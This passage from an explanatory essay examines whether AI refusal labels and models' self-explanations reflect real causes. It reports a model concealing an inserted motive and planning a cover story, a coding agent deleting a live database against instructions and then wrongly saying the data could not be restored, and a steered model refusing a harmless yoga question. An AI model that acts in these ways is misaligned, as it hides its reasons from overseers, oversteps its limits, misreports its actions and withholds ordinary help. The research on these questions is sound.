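A reason that played no part in the decision it was recorded for can still affect later ones. In a smaller follow-up, Magistrali and Shani found that, even without adversaries, groups that read genuine explanations dismissed the alert more often than groups that read random words of the same length. Similarly, a "cyber" label that a program added for filing could cause the next refusal if a later gate consulted the user's history.

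### Counting causes in an invented example

The share of labels that give the cause of a refusal can differ from the share that describe the request correctly. The invented numbers below show how large the difference can be.

A service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 seek malware. Its gate catches 95 of the 100 and flags 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198 requests. The gate therefore refuses 293 requests and records each as "cyber". We assume for now that the model would have answered all of them.

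The "cyber" label caused all 293 refusals, since each request would have gone through without it. But only 95 of the requests (32%) sought malware, so someone who reads the label as a finding about the user will be wrong about two times in three.

Most of this error occurs because malware requests are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests had sought malware, the same gate would have caught 950 of them and wrongly flagged 180 others. The label would then have been correct for 84% of refusals, though it would still have explained all of them.

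Now suppose the model itself refuses another 60 requests that passed the gate, and a logging program labels these "cyber" afterwards. The log then contains 353 refusals, and the label caused 293 of them, or 83%.

| Refusals labelled "cyber" | Number | Did the label cause the refusal? | Did the request seek malware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, malware request | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| Gate, other request | 198 | Yes | No |
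| Model, labelled afterwards | 60 | No | 5 at most |

The last cell follows from the gate having missed only five malware requests, which means at least 55 of the model's 60 refusals must have had some other basis. Perhaps the model objected to a request for dangerous medical advice, and the logging program had no better category. A developer who adjusts the gate to reduce wrong refusals will not affect any of these 60. All 353 rows look the same, so the developer can't tell which refusals came from the model unless the log also records the component that refused. Anthropic's separate stop reason for classifier blocks provides roughly this information.

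The model would not have answered everything the gate refused, because models also learn to refuse malware requests. Suppose it would have refused 80 of the 95 malware requests that the gate caught. If we remove the label from all 293 requests, only 213 get an answer. The label still explains all 293 original refusals, because the gate stopped the other 80 requests before the model could refuse them. An edit test therefore has to track which component stopped the request as well as whether the user got an answer.

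### Why a true record can explain so little

Suppose the administrator is one of the 198. The gate refused the request because of its label, so the record is true. The administrator will still want to know why the classifier labelled a harmless scan "cyber", and the record contains nothing about that.

Researchers ran into this limit in the 1970s with programs whose records were far more complete. MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing infections, let doctors question it during a consultation. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN displays the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established three properties of the organism, including its shape. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence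 (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the goal the rule serves, which is to identify the organism. Typing HOW shows where an established fact came from. One property came from another rule, and for a second property MYCIN prints "You said so", with the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN drew these answers from a record it built during the consultation, called the history tree. Each node held a goal and the program's attempts to reach it, either by asking the doctor or by trying rules. The tree also recorded whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why. The same rules produced the diagnosis, so the record was causal in the same sense as the gate's label, and it covered every step.

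Clancey later tried to use MYCIN's explanations to teach medical students and was surprised by how little they achieved. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule includes neither fact because MYCIN could apply the age limit correctly without them. A student who asked for the medical reason could only be shown the rule again.

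The order of MYCIN's questions was even harder to explain. Within a rule, the order of the conditions often reflected a doctor's approach, such as establishing that the patient has meningitis before asking whether the cause is bacterial, but the program stored only the order. The order of the rules themselves had no medical basis. MYCIN tried them by number, and the numbers depended on when someone had entered each rule. If a student asked why the program considered alcoholism before steroids, a medical teacher could easily think of a sensible reason, but the true reason would be that rule 535 comes before rule 543.

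Swartout found the same gap in a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. The program could translate its steps into English. It could report, for instance, that it had set a reduction factor to 0.75 because the patient's calcium was high, but not that high calcium makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely. In informal trials in 1979, one user asked why the program called for a temporary reduction, and Swartout had to answer in person that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compares such a program to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The program could run without the medical knowledge its programmer had needed to write it.

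One fix was to attach a prepared sentence to each part of the program. Swartout objected that programmers can change the code and forget to update the sentence, which gradually stops matching what the program does. The fixed messages that come with modern refusals carry a similar risk. A company can retrain its classifier to flag a wider range of requests and leave the "cyber" message unchanged.

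Swartout's own solution was to record the reasons while building the program. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a system that wrote much of the digitalis program automatically by breaking abstract goals into smaller steps. It drew on one store of medical facts, such as the effect of calcium on the heart, and another of methods, such as checking for anything that makes a patient more sensitive to a drug. The system recorded the facts and methods it used as it broke down each goal. When a doctor asked why the program was lowering the dose, XPLAIN traced the current step back through this record and produced the medical justification.

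This worked because the justifications had gone into the program in the first place. A trained classifier has no such justifications to trace. Training adjusts its numbers until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples, and no step includes a reason for flagging this scan. A company could publish its labelling policy and its examples, which would explain why it built a classifier to catch malware requests but not why the classifier produced a score of 0.83.

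Looking back ten years later in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) doubted justifications even for rules that people had written by hand. He observes that people can find any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change. He came to prefer a design rationale, which describes how the previous version fell short in use. For a gate, this might record that the old classifier missed a certain kind of malware request and that the new one flags more scans as a result. Such a note would not identify the cause of a particular refusal, but it might help the administrator more than the label does.

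### Named concepts and leakage

The classifier can also be made to work through intermediate steps that people can read. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One predicts a set of named concepts from the input, ĉ = g(x), and the other predicts the final class from those concepts alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). For the network scan, the concepts might be "covers many addresses", "targets someone else's network" and "asks to avoid detection". The administrator could then see that the second concept had triggered the refusal, correct its value and get a new decision.

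This approach is attractive because the model is built to make its decisions through the concepts. Researchers can also search a finished model for internal patterns that match human concepts, but concepts found this way may play no part in the model's decisions (*Gated Concept Adapters*, 2026). The same paper points out that concepts are harder to list in advance for text than for images, since they depend on the task and the context. This is an obstacle for a classifier that reads requests.

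Even when a model must use named concepts to reach its decision, their scores can contain information that the names don't suggest. A concept's score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that it can encode more than the probability that the concept is present. For example, "asks to avoid detection" might score 0.31 for requests in one writing style and 0.34 in another, and malware requests might tend to use the second style. The final part of the model could then learn to use this difference in its decision. A person would read both scores as "probably absent" and look for the reason elsewhere.

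This is called leakage, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it precisely. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it and Y the final class. The concept leaks if knowing Ĉ reduces uncertainty about Y more than knowing C does, written I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where I is mutual information. Some models also let information bypass the concepts entirely, because their final part computes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is an unrestricted summary of the input x.

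Leakage depends partly on how the model is trained. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) distinguishes between training the final part on the true concept labels, training it on the predictions of a finished concept part, and training both parts together. Joint training rewards the concept part for passing along whatever helps with the final answer, even if that information doesn't match the name of the concept carrying it. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the small differences between scores, but according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, this only reduces leakage and doesn't eliminate it.

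Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, estimated how much of the accuracy of concept bottleneck models their concepts can account for. They used the field's standard test, 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for features such as wing colour. When they gave ordinary classifiers only the human labels for each photograph, the best one identified 37.5% of the birds. The reported accuracy of widely used concept bottleneck models is above 70%. The comparison is rough, because a single online worker labelled each photograph and a model may use finer evidence than a yes-or-no label can record, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

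The concept embedding model partly bypassed the scores that people see. For each concept, it keeps a visible score and a list of internal numbers that nobody inspects. When trained on the labels for individual photographs, it identified 67.5% of the birds. A simple classifier reached 52.2% using only the visible scores and 68.6% using the internal numbers, so the internal numbers held information that the visible scores lacked.

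The scores were also misleading. The usual training labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so a model that recognises the species can get all the concepts right without detecting them in the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that could use only small patches of each photograph, so they could see where each score came from. When trained on the usual labels, it scored bodies, wings and tails mostly from the bird's head. They also blurred the relevant body part in photographs given to the concept embedding model. Its score for the concept fell by only 0.034 on average, barely more than when they blurred a random area, yet the species it predicted changed in 19.4% of cases.

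This undermines corrections as well as explanations. If the score for "curved beak" really tracks the species, the final part of the model has learned to use it as evidence of the species. A person who corrects the score after looking at the beak is therefore changing the model's evidence about the species. In the same way, an administrator might correct "targets someone else's network" and find that the decision does not change, or changes for no sensible reason.

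Leakage can be avoided. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a model that still classifies well must be getting its information some other way. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one, while an older type leaked strongly through its continuous scores.

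*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage is defensible when the list of concepts is incomplete, because a model restricted to that list may perform much worse. Saralajew and colleagues partly agree, but they want developers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. In a gate, a strict bottleneck would give the administrator a truer reason, but it might also refuse more harmless scans or miss more malware.

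Even a bottleneck without leaks can base its decisions on a bad reason. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that trains a bottleneck to imitate an existing classifier and has an automated agent name the concepts. It warns that if the original classifier relies on a shortcut, a faithful copy may reproduce the shortcut without exposing it. For example, if the original classifier reacts to the word "scan" next to a range of addresses, the copy could contain a concept that reacts to the same thing, and the agent might name it "network reconnaissance".

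## What happens when people or models are asked afterwards why they acted?

If the decision record doesn't contain the cause of a refusal, the administrator can still ask the system why it refused. Decades ago, psychologists asked people why they had acted as they did and found that a sincere answer can be wrong.

### Stockings, split brains and swapped photographs

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, chose the best pair and explained the choice. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but they described differences in quality and none mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position had influenced them, nearly all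 denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions from a general theory of what causes what. People regard a good knit as a reason to buy a pair of stockings, but they don't think of the pair's position on the right as one. As evidence for their account, Nisbett and Wilson noted that outsiders who had only heard an experiment described guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. On their account, people can still be right, and should be when the real cause is easy to notice and is the kind of thing they expect to have that effect. Someone who says they left a building because the fire alarm rang is nearly always correct, even though a bystander could have given the same answer.

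Split-brain patients are a more extreme case. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of their brains to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a snow scene that only the right half of his brain could see and a chicken claw that only the left half could see, then asked him to point to matching pictures. His left hand, which the right half controls, chose a shovel, and his right hand chose a chicken. The patient explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He wasn't hiding the snow scene, because the left half of his brain controlled his speech and had seen the shovel but not the snow. The case shows that someone can invent a reason without noticing, but few people have had this operation, so it doesn't show how often ordinary people do it.

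In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researcher then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice, but on some trials used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons that fitted the wrong face. For example, a man who had chosen a dark-haired woman might say he preferred blondes. The researchers called this choice blindness.

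A critic of the stockings study could argue that a shopper really had felt a difference, but a reason that fits only the rejected face can't explain why someone chose the other one. According to the British Psychological Society's digest of the face study, people's reasons for swapped faces were as detailed, confident and emotional as their reasons for real choices. A listener therefore couldn't have told which reasons were invented. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented the method as a remedy for an odd situation in which psychologists constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson but no experimental programme continued their work.

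### When people get their reasons right

Two psychologists soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper had never defined the "processes" that people supposedly can't report. They also reanalysed data from one of Nisbett's studies and found clear evidence that participants did have access to the causes of their judgments. They recommended studying when people have this access, instead of whether they have it at all.

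*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* objects to the comparison with outsiders because agreement between participants and observers doesn't show that participants lack access to their own cognitive processes. In the fire alarm example, the bystander guesses why the person left, while the person who left may remember, but both give the same answer.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) offers a different reading of the stocking study, arguing that sceptics have misidentified what introspection should be able to detect. Perhaps the last pair a shopper handled really did feel softest, and the shopper correctly reported choosing it for that reason. The pair's position would then have affected how it felt, and that feeling would have affected the choice. The shopper would be wrong that the pair was softer and unaware of the effect of position, but right about the immediate cause of the choice.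 Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

Researchers compared people who thought aloud during tasks with people who described their thinking afterwards. The later descriptions contained substantial forgetting or invention in every task.

A choice blindness experiment suggests that people can give their real reason for a choice even when they don't notice that the choice has been swapped. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, hired 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers, the kind of work companies use to train their models. Four times per person, the page that asked for a justification displayed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One praised the "specific and accurate information" in a rejected answer that called Lucifer a planet. But some others who missed the swap gave justifications that matched the answer they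 had originally preferred, not the one on the screen.

### Inserting a reason into a model's chain of thought

Because an open-weight model's chain of thought is text and the model continues from whatever is there, researchers can come close to inserting a thought and then asking about it, which they can't do with a person. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method to control the cause of a model's answer.

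The researchers wrote 50 questions that ask for a list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that models almost always include, in this case Einstein. They then inserted a passage into the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that item out and a reason for doing so. The reason was hatred of humans in the "extreme" version and something milder in the "plausible" version, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. After the model finished its reasoning and wrote the list, the researchers asked why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

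Three models answered each question 100 times per condition. An answer counted as disclosure only if it gave a reason equivalent to the inserted one and presented it as part of the model's own decision. Another model scored the answers and agreed with the majority of three human judges on 93.6% of a sample of 500.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected item in list, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
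| Expected item in list, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Expected item in list, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Disclosure, extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Disclosure, plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers, but when the reason it gave was extreme, the models rarely mentioned it. They usually gave a respectable reason instead, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Hao and colleagues repeated the test with the hatred worded more politely, and with a wish to deceive humans instead. Disclosure rates stayed between about 3% and 20%, so the shouting and hate speech did not cause the low rates.

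Some of these numbers are hard to interpret because every inserted passage contained both an order to avoid the item and a reason for avoiding it, and the order may have caused most of the omissions. The two Qwen models dropped the item about as often when the reason was mild as when it was hateful. If the order was enough by itself, a model that answered "I decided to leave him out" would have been partly right, but the scoring would have counted this as non-disclosure.

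The disclosure rates also seem to include lists that still contained the expected item, because the paper reports 30,000 follow-up answers, the same as the total number of lists with an inserted reason. DeepSeek-R1 still named the item in 43.6% of the plausible cases, so it had no omission to explain in those. If all its disclosures came from the other 56.4%, its disclosure rate among them was about 63%, rather than 35%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5% to 7%, so the main finding still holds, but DeepSeek-R1 may disclose plausible reasons much more often than the table suggests.

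### Could the models still see the inserted reason?

A model can conceal a reason only if it has some access to that reason. Chat software for reasoning models often deletes the earlier chain of thought before the next turn, as the standard conversation formats for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 do. A model whose reasoning has been deleted resembles the split-brain patient, because it sees a list without Einstein and has to work out why someone would write such a list.

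Hao and colleagues do not state in their March preprint whether the inserted text stayed in view for the 30,000 follow-ups, and the two complete DeepSeek-R1 conversations in the appendices give mixed evidence. In one, the model's reasoning about the follow-up question contains a reference to a "personal resentment toward humanity", a decision that this can't be revealed, and a plan for a cover story in which Einstein's work of 1905 to 1915 was "technically pre-20th-century". It ends with "the user must never know". That motive would have been very hard to guess, so the earlier reasoning must have been available. In the other conversation, the reasoning describes the omission only as deliberate and provocative, which the model could have inferred from its visible answer.

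The disclosure rates also indicate that the reasoning was visible to the model at least some of the time. Qwen3-235B disclosed the extreme reason in 17.9% of cases, and a model that couldn't see the text would almost never mention hatred of humans by chance.

The study's control condition doesn't show how often this happens. For the scientists question, the researchers inserted a reason to leave out Newton: he lived in the wrong century. All three models disclosed reasons of this kind more than 95% of the time. This shows that the scoring can detect disclosures, but a model without access to its earlier reasoning would give the same reason about Newton.

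The best evidence of concealment is a small case study in which Hao and colleagues put the hateful text in different places. When it was in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 accurately replied that the user had told it to leave out Abraham Lincoln. When it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model normally receives again with each turn, the model claimed to have focused on presidents who reshaped the nation's borders or government. The real instruction was presumably still in its input when it wrote this. However, the same system prompt also told the model that its reasoning was private and that the user couldn't see it without permission. The printed conversations about Einstein begin with the same statement. A model that doesn't reveal the instruction in this setting may be following what looks like a confidentiality rule.

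The study therefore shows that concealment happens, but the non-disclosure rate of over 90% doesn't measure how often, because some of those answers may come from models that no longer had access to the reason.

In Wu's experiment, some models were more likely to accept a false claim about their own choice when they could no longer see their original explanation. Besides the human participants, Wu tested 15 models by telling each one that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this claim 1.5% of the time when its explanation was still in the conversation, and 51.7% of the time when only its choice remained. Only four of the models became significantly easier to fool without their explanations, and six caught nearly every false claim either way.

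*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tested the difference between a missing reason and a hidden one more directly. The researchers told a model to choose secretly from ten options. Nothing in the model recorded a particular choice, because every run had the same text up to that point and so the same internal state. The model's later answers were spread across the ten options. It had no secret to hide, though an observer could easily have thought it was lying about one. When the researchers wrote a specific choice into the context and labelled it secret, the model gave that choice a probability of about 99.9% when answering. Its explanations followed the same pattern. The model recovered a reason that was already in the context, but when it had only just picked an option, it gave reasons that fitted the pick.

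### What the sycophancy and deception signals show

Hao and colleagues also examined the activations of the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, while it explained itself. By comparing a model's activations on contrasting examples, researchers can find a pattern that tends to accompany a trait such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They can then measure how strongly that pattern appears elsewhere. During invented explanations, alignment with the sycophancy pattern reached 0.56, compared with 0.44 for a pattern labelled "evil" and 0.41 for dishonesty. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that the inventions are systematic.

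These figures are the highest values for any of the 50 questions, so they may be far from typical. In a better comparison, added in the July version of the paper, the average sycophancy score just before the model began its reply was +0.25 when it went on to withhold the extreme reason and −0.29 when it went on to disclose it. That makes it harder to dismiss the signal as a by-product of polite wording. But Qwen3-8B disclosed the extreme reason only 1% of the time, or in about 50 answers out of 5,000, and as many as 24 of those came from a single question. The researchers also didn't change the signal to see whether disclosure changed with it.

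They made this comparison only for sycophancy, so the evidence for deception is considerably weaker. Even a reliable sycophancy signal could come from a model that had lost the reason and was trying to please, or from one that was hiding it. Similarly, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when an explanation omits a known cause, readers can't tell from the transcript whether the model used information about that cause without naming it or didn't use it at all.

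### Wrong explanations with nothing to hide

A model's explanation can differ from how it reached its answer even in arithmetic, where it has little reason to protect its image. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer, while another determined that it must end in 5, because the numbers end in 6 and 9. The model combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

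That description gives a valid way to add 36 and 59, but the researchers found the model doing something else. They suggested that it had learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had separately learned to do arithmetic by a method nobody had described to it. If a model gets its own method wrong here, an invented explanation elsewhere isn't enough to show that it intended to deceive.

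Models can also do the right thing for the wrong stated reason. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models choose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The effects on the hardware were hard to observe, and the models' choices succeeded more often than their explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points. In a second task, the models adjusted the training settings of a machine learning model. The relevant signals were easy to see, and the models' diagnoses were right more often than the resulting changes helped. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. They were about why an action works, not why the model chose it, but they show the same habit of giving a usual cause when the actual one is unknown.

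The habit matters more when something has gone wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives. The database belonged to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told the agent not to make further changes without permission. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and "panicked". It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to.

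Parts of that account can be checked against a log, including whether the queries came back empty, which command the agent ran and whether an instruction against changes was in force. The agent's claim that it panicked is harder to check. A junior programmer might say the same after such a mistake, and the agent's training data included many accounts of people making mistakes. To test the claim, someone would have to return the session to the moment before the deletion, replace the empty results with normal ones and see whether the agent still ran the command. Replit's main fix was to separate customers' development databases from their live ones, which would help regardless of why the agent ran the command.

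### Why do models do this?

The simplest account, from Herrewijnen and colleagues, is that models lack access to the cause of their actions. If this is right, a model should have little information about itself that an outsider lacks.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested 12 model configurations on nine sets of behaviour, such as giving in to pushback or lying under pressure. They asked each model how often it would behave that way in different situations and compared its predictions with what it did. When the model saw only a description of the situation, the correlation was 0.04 (1 would be perfect and 0 useless). Showing it the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But the same model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its own behaviour just as well (0.28). This test resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison between participants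 and outsiders and has the same weakness, since agreement between the two sets of answers doesn't prove that the model lacks introspective access. Blandfort and Pawar partly deal with this by choosing several behaviours on which models differ a lot, so that knowledge of itself could give a model an advantage over general knowledge of AI.

Other results suggest that models have some access to facts about themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation from another model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code could say that they write insecure code, without being trained to describe it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found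 an advantage for self-explanation after special training. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage when two small models learned to predict either themselves or each other.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model predicts its own behaviour better than others do because it uses the same learned concepts to predict as to act. It can do this without observing its own processing. Rereading the same input would also help a model explain a specific case, as in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but would help much less with the general forecasts that Blandfort and Pawar asked for.

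Missing access explains why a model might be wrong, and imitation explains why it answers confidently instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Models learn from text in which people who explain themselves nearly always give a reason, and usually a conventional one. The schoolbook addition and the panicking agent both fit this explanation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports another result that fits. A model clung to an earlier answer when the answer was presented as its own, but hardly at all when the researchers attributed it to another model, and people defend their own past choices in much the same way.

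The third account is that companies train models to produce answers that people approve of, and people approve more of respectable reasons than of ugly ones. Blandfort and Pawar found a bias of this kind in questions about harmful behaviours, where models gave rates 0.15 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) for themselves than for AI agents in general. Lack of access can't easily explain this, because the model had the same information whichever it was asked about. Imitation might explain it, since people flatter themselves too.

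An explanation can win approval without flattering the person or model that gives it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing, then learned the truth and explained their reasoning. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, and in 68 it used some form of the word "stereotype", often about its own reasoning. The study found that the model that described the bias most fluently also showed it most strongly. A confession, like an excuse, may be given for its effect on the listener. The approval account is therefore hard to test, because it can explain both boasting and apology unless researchers specify beforehand which answer a listener would prefer.

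In the thought-injection results, all three models disclosed mild reasons far more often than hateful ones. This seems to be good evidence for approval, but mild reasons are also easier to guess. A model without access to its earlier reasoning might well suggest that it left out Coca-Cola because of concerns about sugar, which was the inserted reason, and the scoring could count this as disclosure.

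*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* offers some evidence that models do not generally hide embarrassing causes of their behaviour. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every model using them made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when the sexes were reversed, so the principle looks like a cover for a preference about sex. But in the study's income predictions, explanations were no more likely to mislead when a person's sex, race or age changed, while changes in education made misleading explanations about 1.4 times as likely. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used complicated evidence than admitting to a bias.

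On this evidence, imitation and lack of access to the true reason probably account for most ordinary false explanations, while training on human approval produces more of them when the true reason would look bad. Only a few clean cases support the claim about approval training. Researchers could test it by repeating the thought-injection study on the same model before and after training on human approval, keeping the earlier reasoning in half of the conversations and deleting it from the other half.

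## Does a model's stated reason for refusing match what made it refuse?

When a language model refuses a harmful request, it usually gives a moral reason. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by stated reason. Four of the 16 were repeat runs of other models on the list, with reasoning mode switched on. The prompts covered 14 kinds of harm, from violent crime to defamation, and 68 came from people's real conversations with chatbots. The models refused in their own words 2,461 times.

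| Reason given | What the model says | Refusals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 1,727 | 70.2% |
| None | It can't help with this | 567 | 23.0% |
| Policy | Its guidelines or programming forbid it | 148 | 6.0% |
| Inability | It lacks the access, knowledge or body to do it | 19 | 0.8% |

Three older models produced most of the refusals that gave no reason. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and two versions of Llama 3.1 gave none in 77% and 68% of theirs. Without these three models, the share of refusals citing ethics rises to 84% and the share giving no reason falls to 9%. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited policy more often than any other model, but in only 21% of its refusals.

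GPT-5.5 sorted the refusals by stated reason, and its label matched the human one in 72 of 77 test cases. It could give each refusal only one label. If a model gave several reasons, GPT-5.5 used the one closest to the words of refusal, so a reply that called a request illegal and then mentioned the model's guidelines might not count towards the share of refusals that cited policy. Li and colleagues also left out 58 requests that a provider's filter had blocked, since the model gave no reason in those cases.

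These shares describe what models say, and they would be the same even if every stated reason were false. All 200 prompts were harmful, so an ethical objection was always available, much as the obesity argument was available to the corrupt finance minister. On the same prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave an ethical reason in 8% of its refusals and its GPT-5.3 did so in 87%. OpenAI may have changed what makes its models refuse, but it seems more likely that it mainly changed how they word refusals. Li and colleagues note that the older models often used something close to a template.

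Even the distinction between ethics and policy is partly a matter of wording. Li and colleagues based it on whether the model attributes its refusal to the request or to the company's rules. If a company trains a model to follow its policy against writing malware, the model could truthfully say it refused because malware is harmful, since harmful requests trigger the refusal, or because of the policy, since the policy shaped its training.

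To check whether a model's stated reason for refusing is true, researchers need to already know what caused the refusal. One way to know is to cause the refusal deliberately.

### The dangers of yoga

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just after the end of each instruction. They then averaged the two sets and subtracted one average from the other:

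r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The result is a vector r, a list of numbers describing how the model's internal state after a harmful instruction typically differs from its state after a harmless one. Each layer and token position gives a slightly different vector, so the researchers compared them and kept the most effective one for each model. To steer the model, they added r to its activations at one layer while it processed a new request.

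They tried this on 100 harmless instructions. The models normally answered such requests, and with the vector added they refused them.

One request was for three benefits of yoga for physical health. Gemma 7B, a small Google model, normally began its list with flexibility and strength. With the vector added, it declined to discuss the subject, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", that the poses can strain the body, and that people should not try them without guidance.

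The vector caused this refusal, since it was the only thing that differed between the two runs. The prompt and the model's weights were the same, and the software always picked the most probable next token, so chance played no part. Yoga can strain the body, but the model presumably had that information in both runs and still answered in the first, so the strain can't explain why it refused in the second.

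This case is also easier to interpret than the experiments in which researchers inserted a hateful passage into a model's chain of thought, because here there was no text the model could have read and then concealed. A change to the model's activations caused the refusal, and the model gave the sort of reason that usually accompanies one.

The model's answer may still describe its own state correctly, even though it is wrong about yoga. The vector comes from comparing harmful with harmless instructions, so it may encode a judgement that the request is harmful as well as a push towards refusing. If so, the researchers made the model treat yoga as dangerous, and the model reported that judgement in its answer.

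Later work weakens this defence. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *HARC* (2026), which builds on their work, explains that the result depends on where in the prompt researchers take the activations. It also says that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts reflects the model's recognition of harm at the last token of the user's instruction, and its commitment to refuse at the tokens that follow, which mark the end of the user's turn. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in different languages, Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the harmfulness and refusal directions and showed that they are separable mechanisms.

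Arditi and colleagues took their vector from the later tokens, so it should mostly carry the push to refuse. It may still carry some of the judgement of harm, because both directions come from the same kind of comparison and they added the vector at every token, including those of the instruction. Measuring activation along the harmfulness direction while the model refuses to discuss yoga would test this more directly. If the activation stayed low, the model would be calling yoga dangerous without representing it as harmful.

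### Eleven vectors and the reasons they produce

The yoga refusal came from a vector based on harmful requests, and the model gave a safety reason. Models also refuse because they lack an ability or can't tell what the user wants. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 vectors from different kinds of refusal to see whether the stated reason would change with the vector.

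Some of the vectors came from requests for help with crime, hate speech or professional advice. Others came from requests that treat the model as a person, ask for something it can't do (such as transcribing audio), or leave out information it needs. One came from harmless requests that look harmful. For each kind, the researchers compared 32 prompts with 32 ordinary ones in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

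The vectors pointed in quite different directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning a right angle. In Gemma 2, the similarity was 0.92 between the vectors for crime and hate speech, but −0.06 between the vector for incomplete requests and the one for harmless requests that look harmful.

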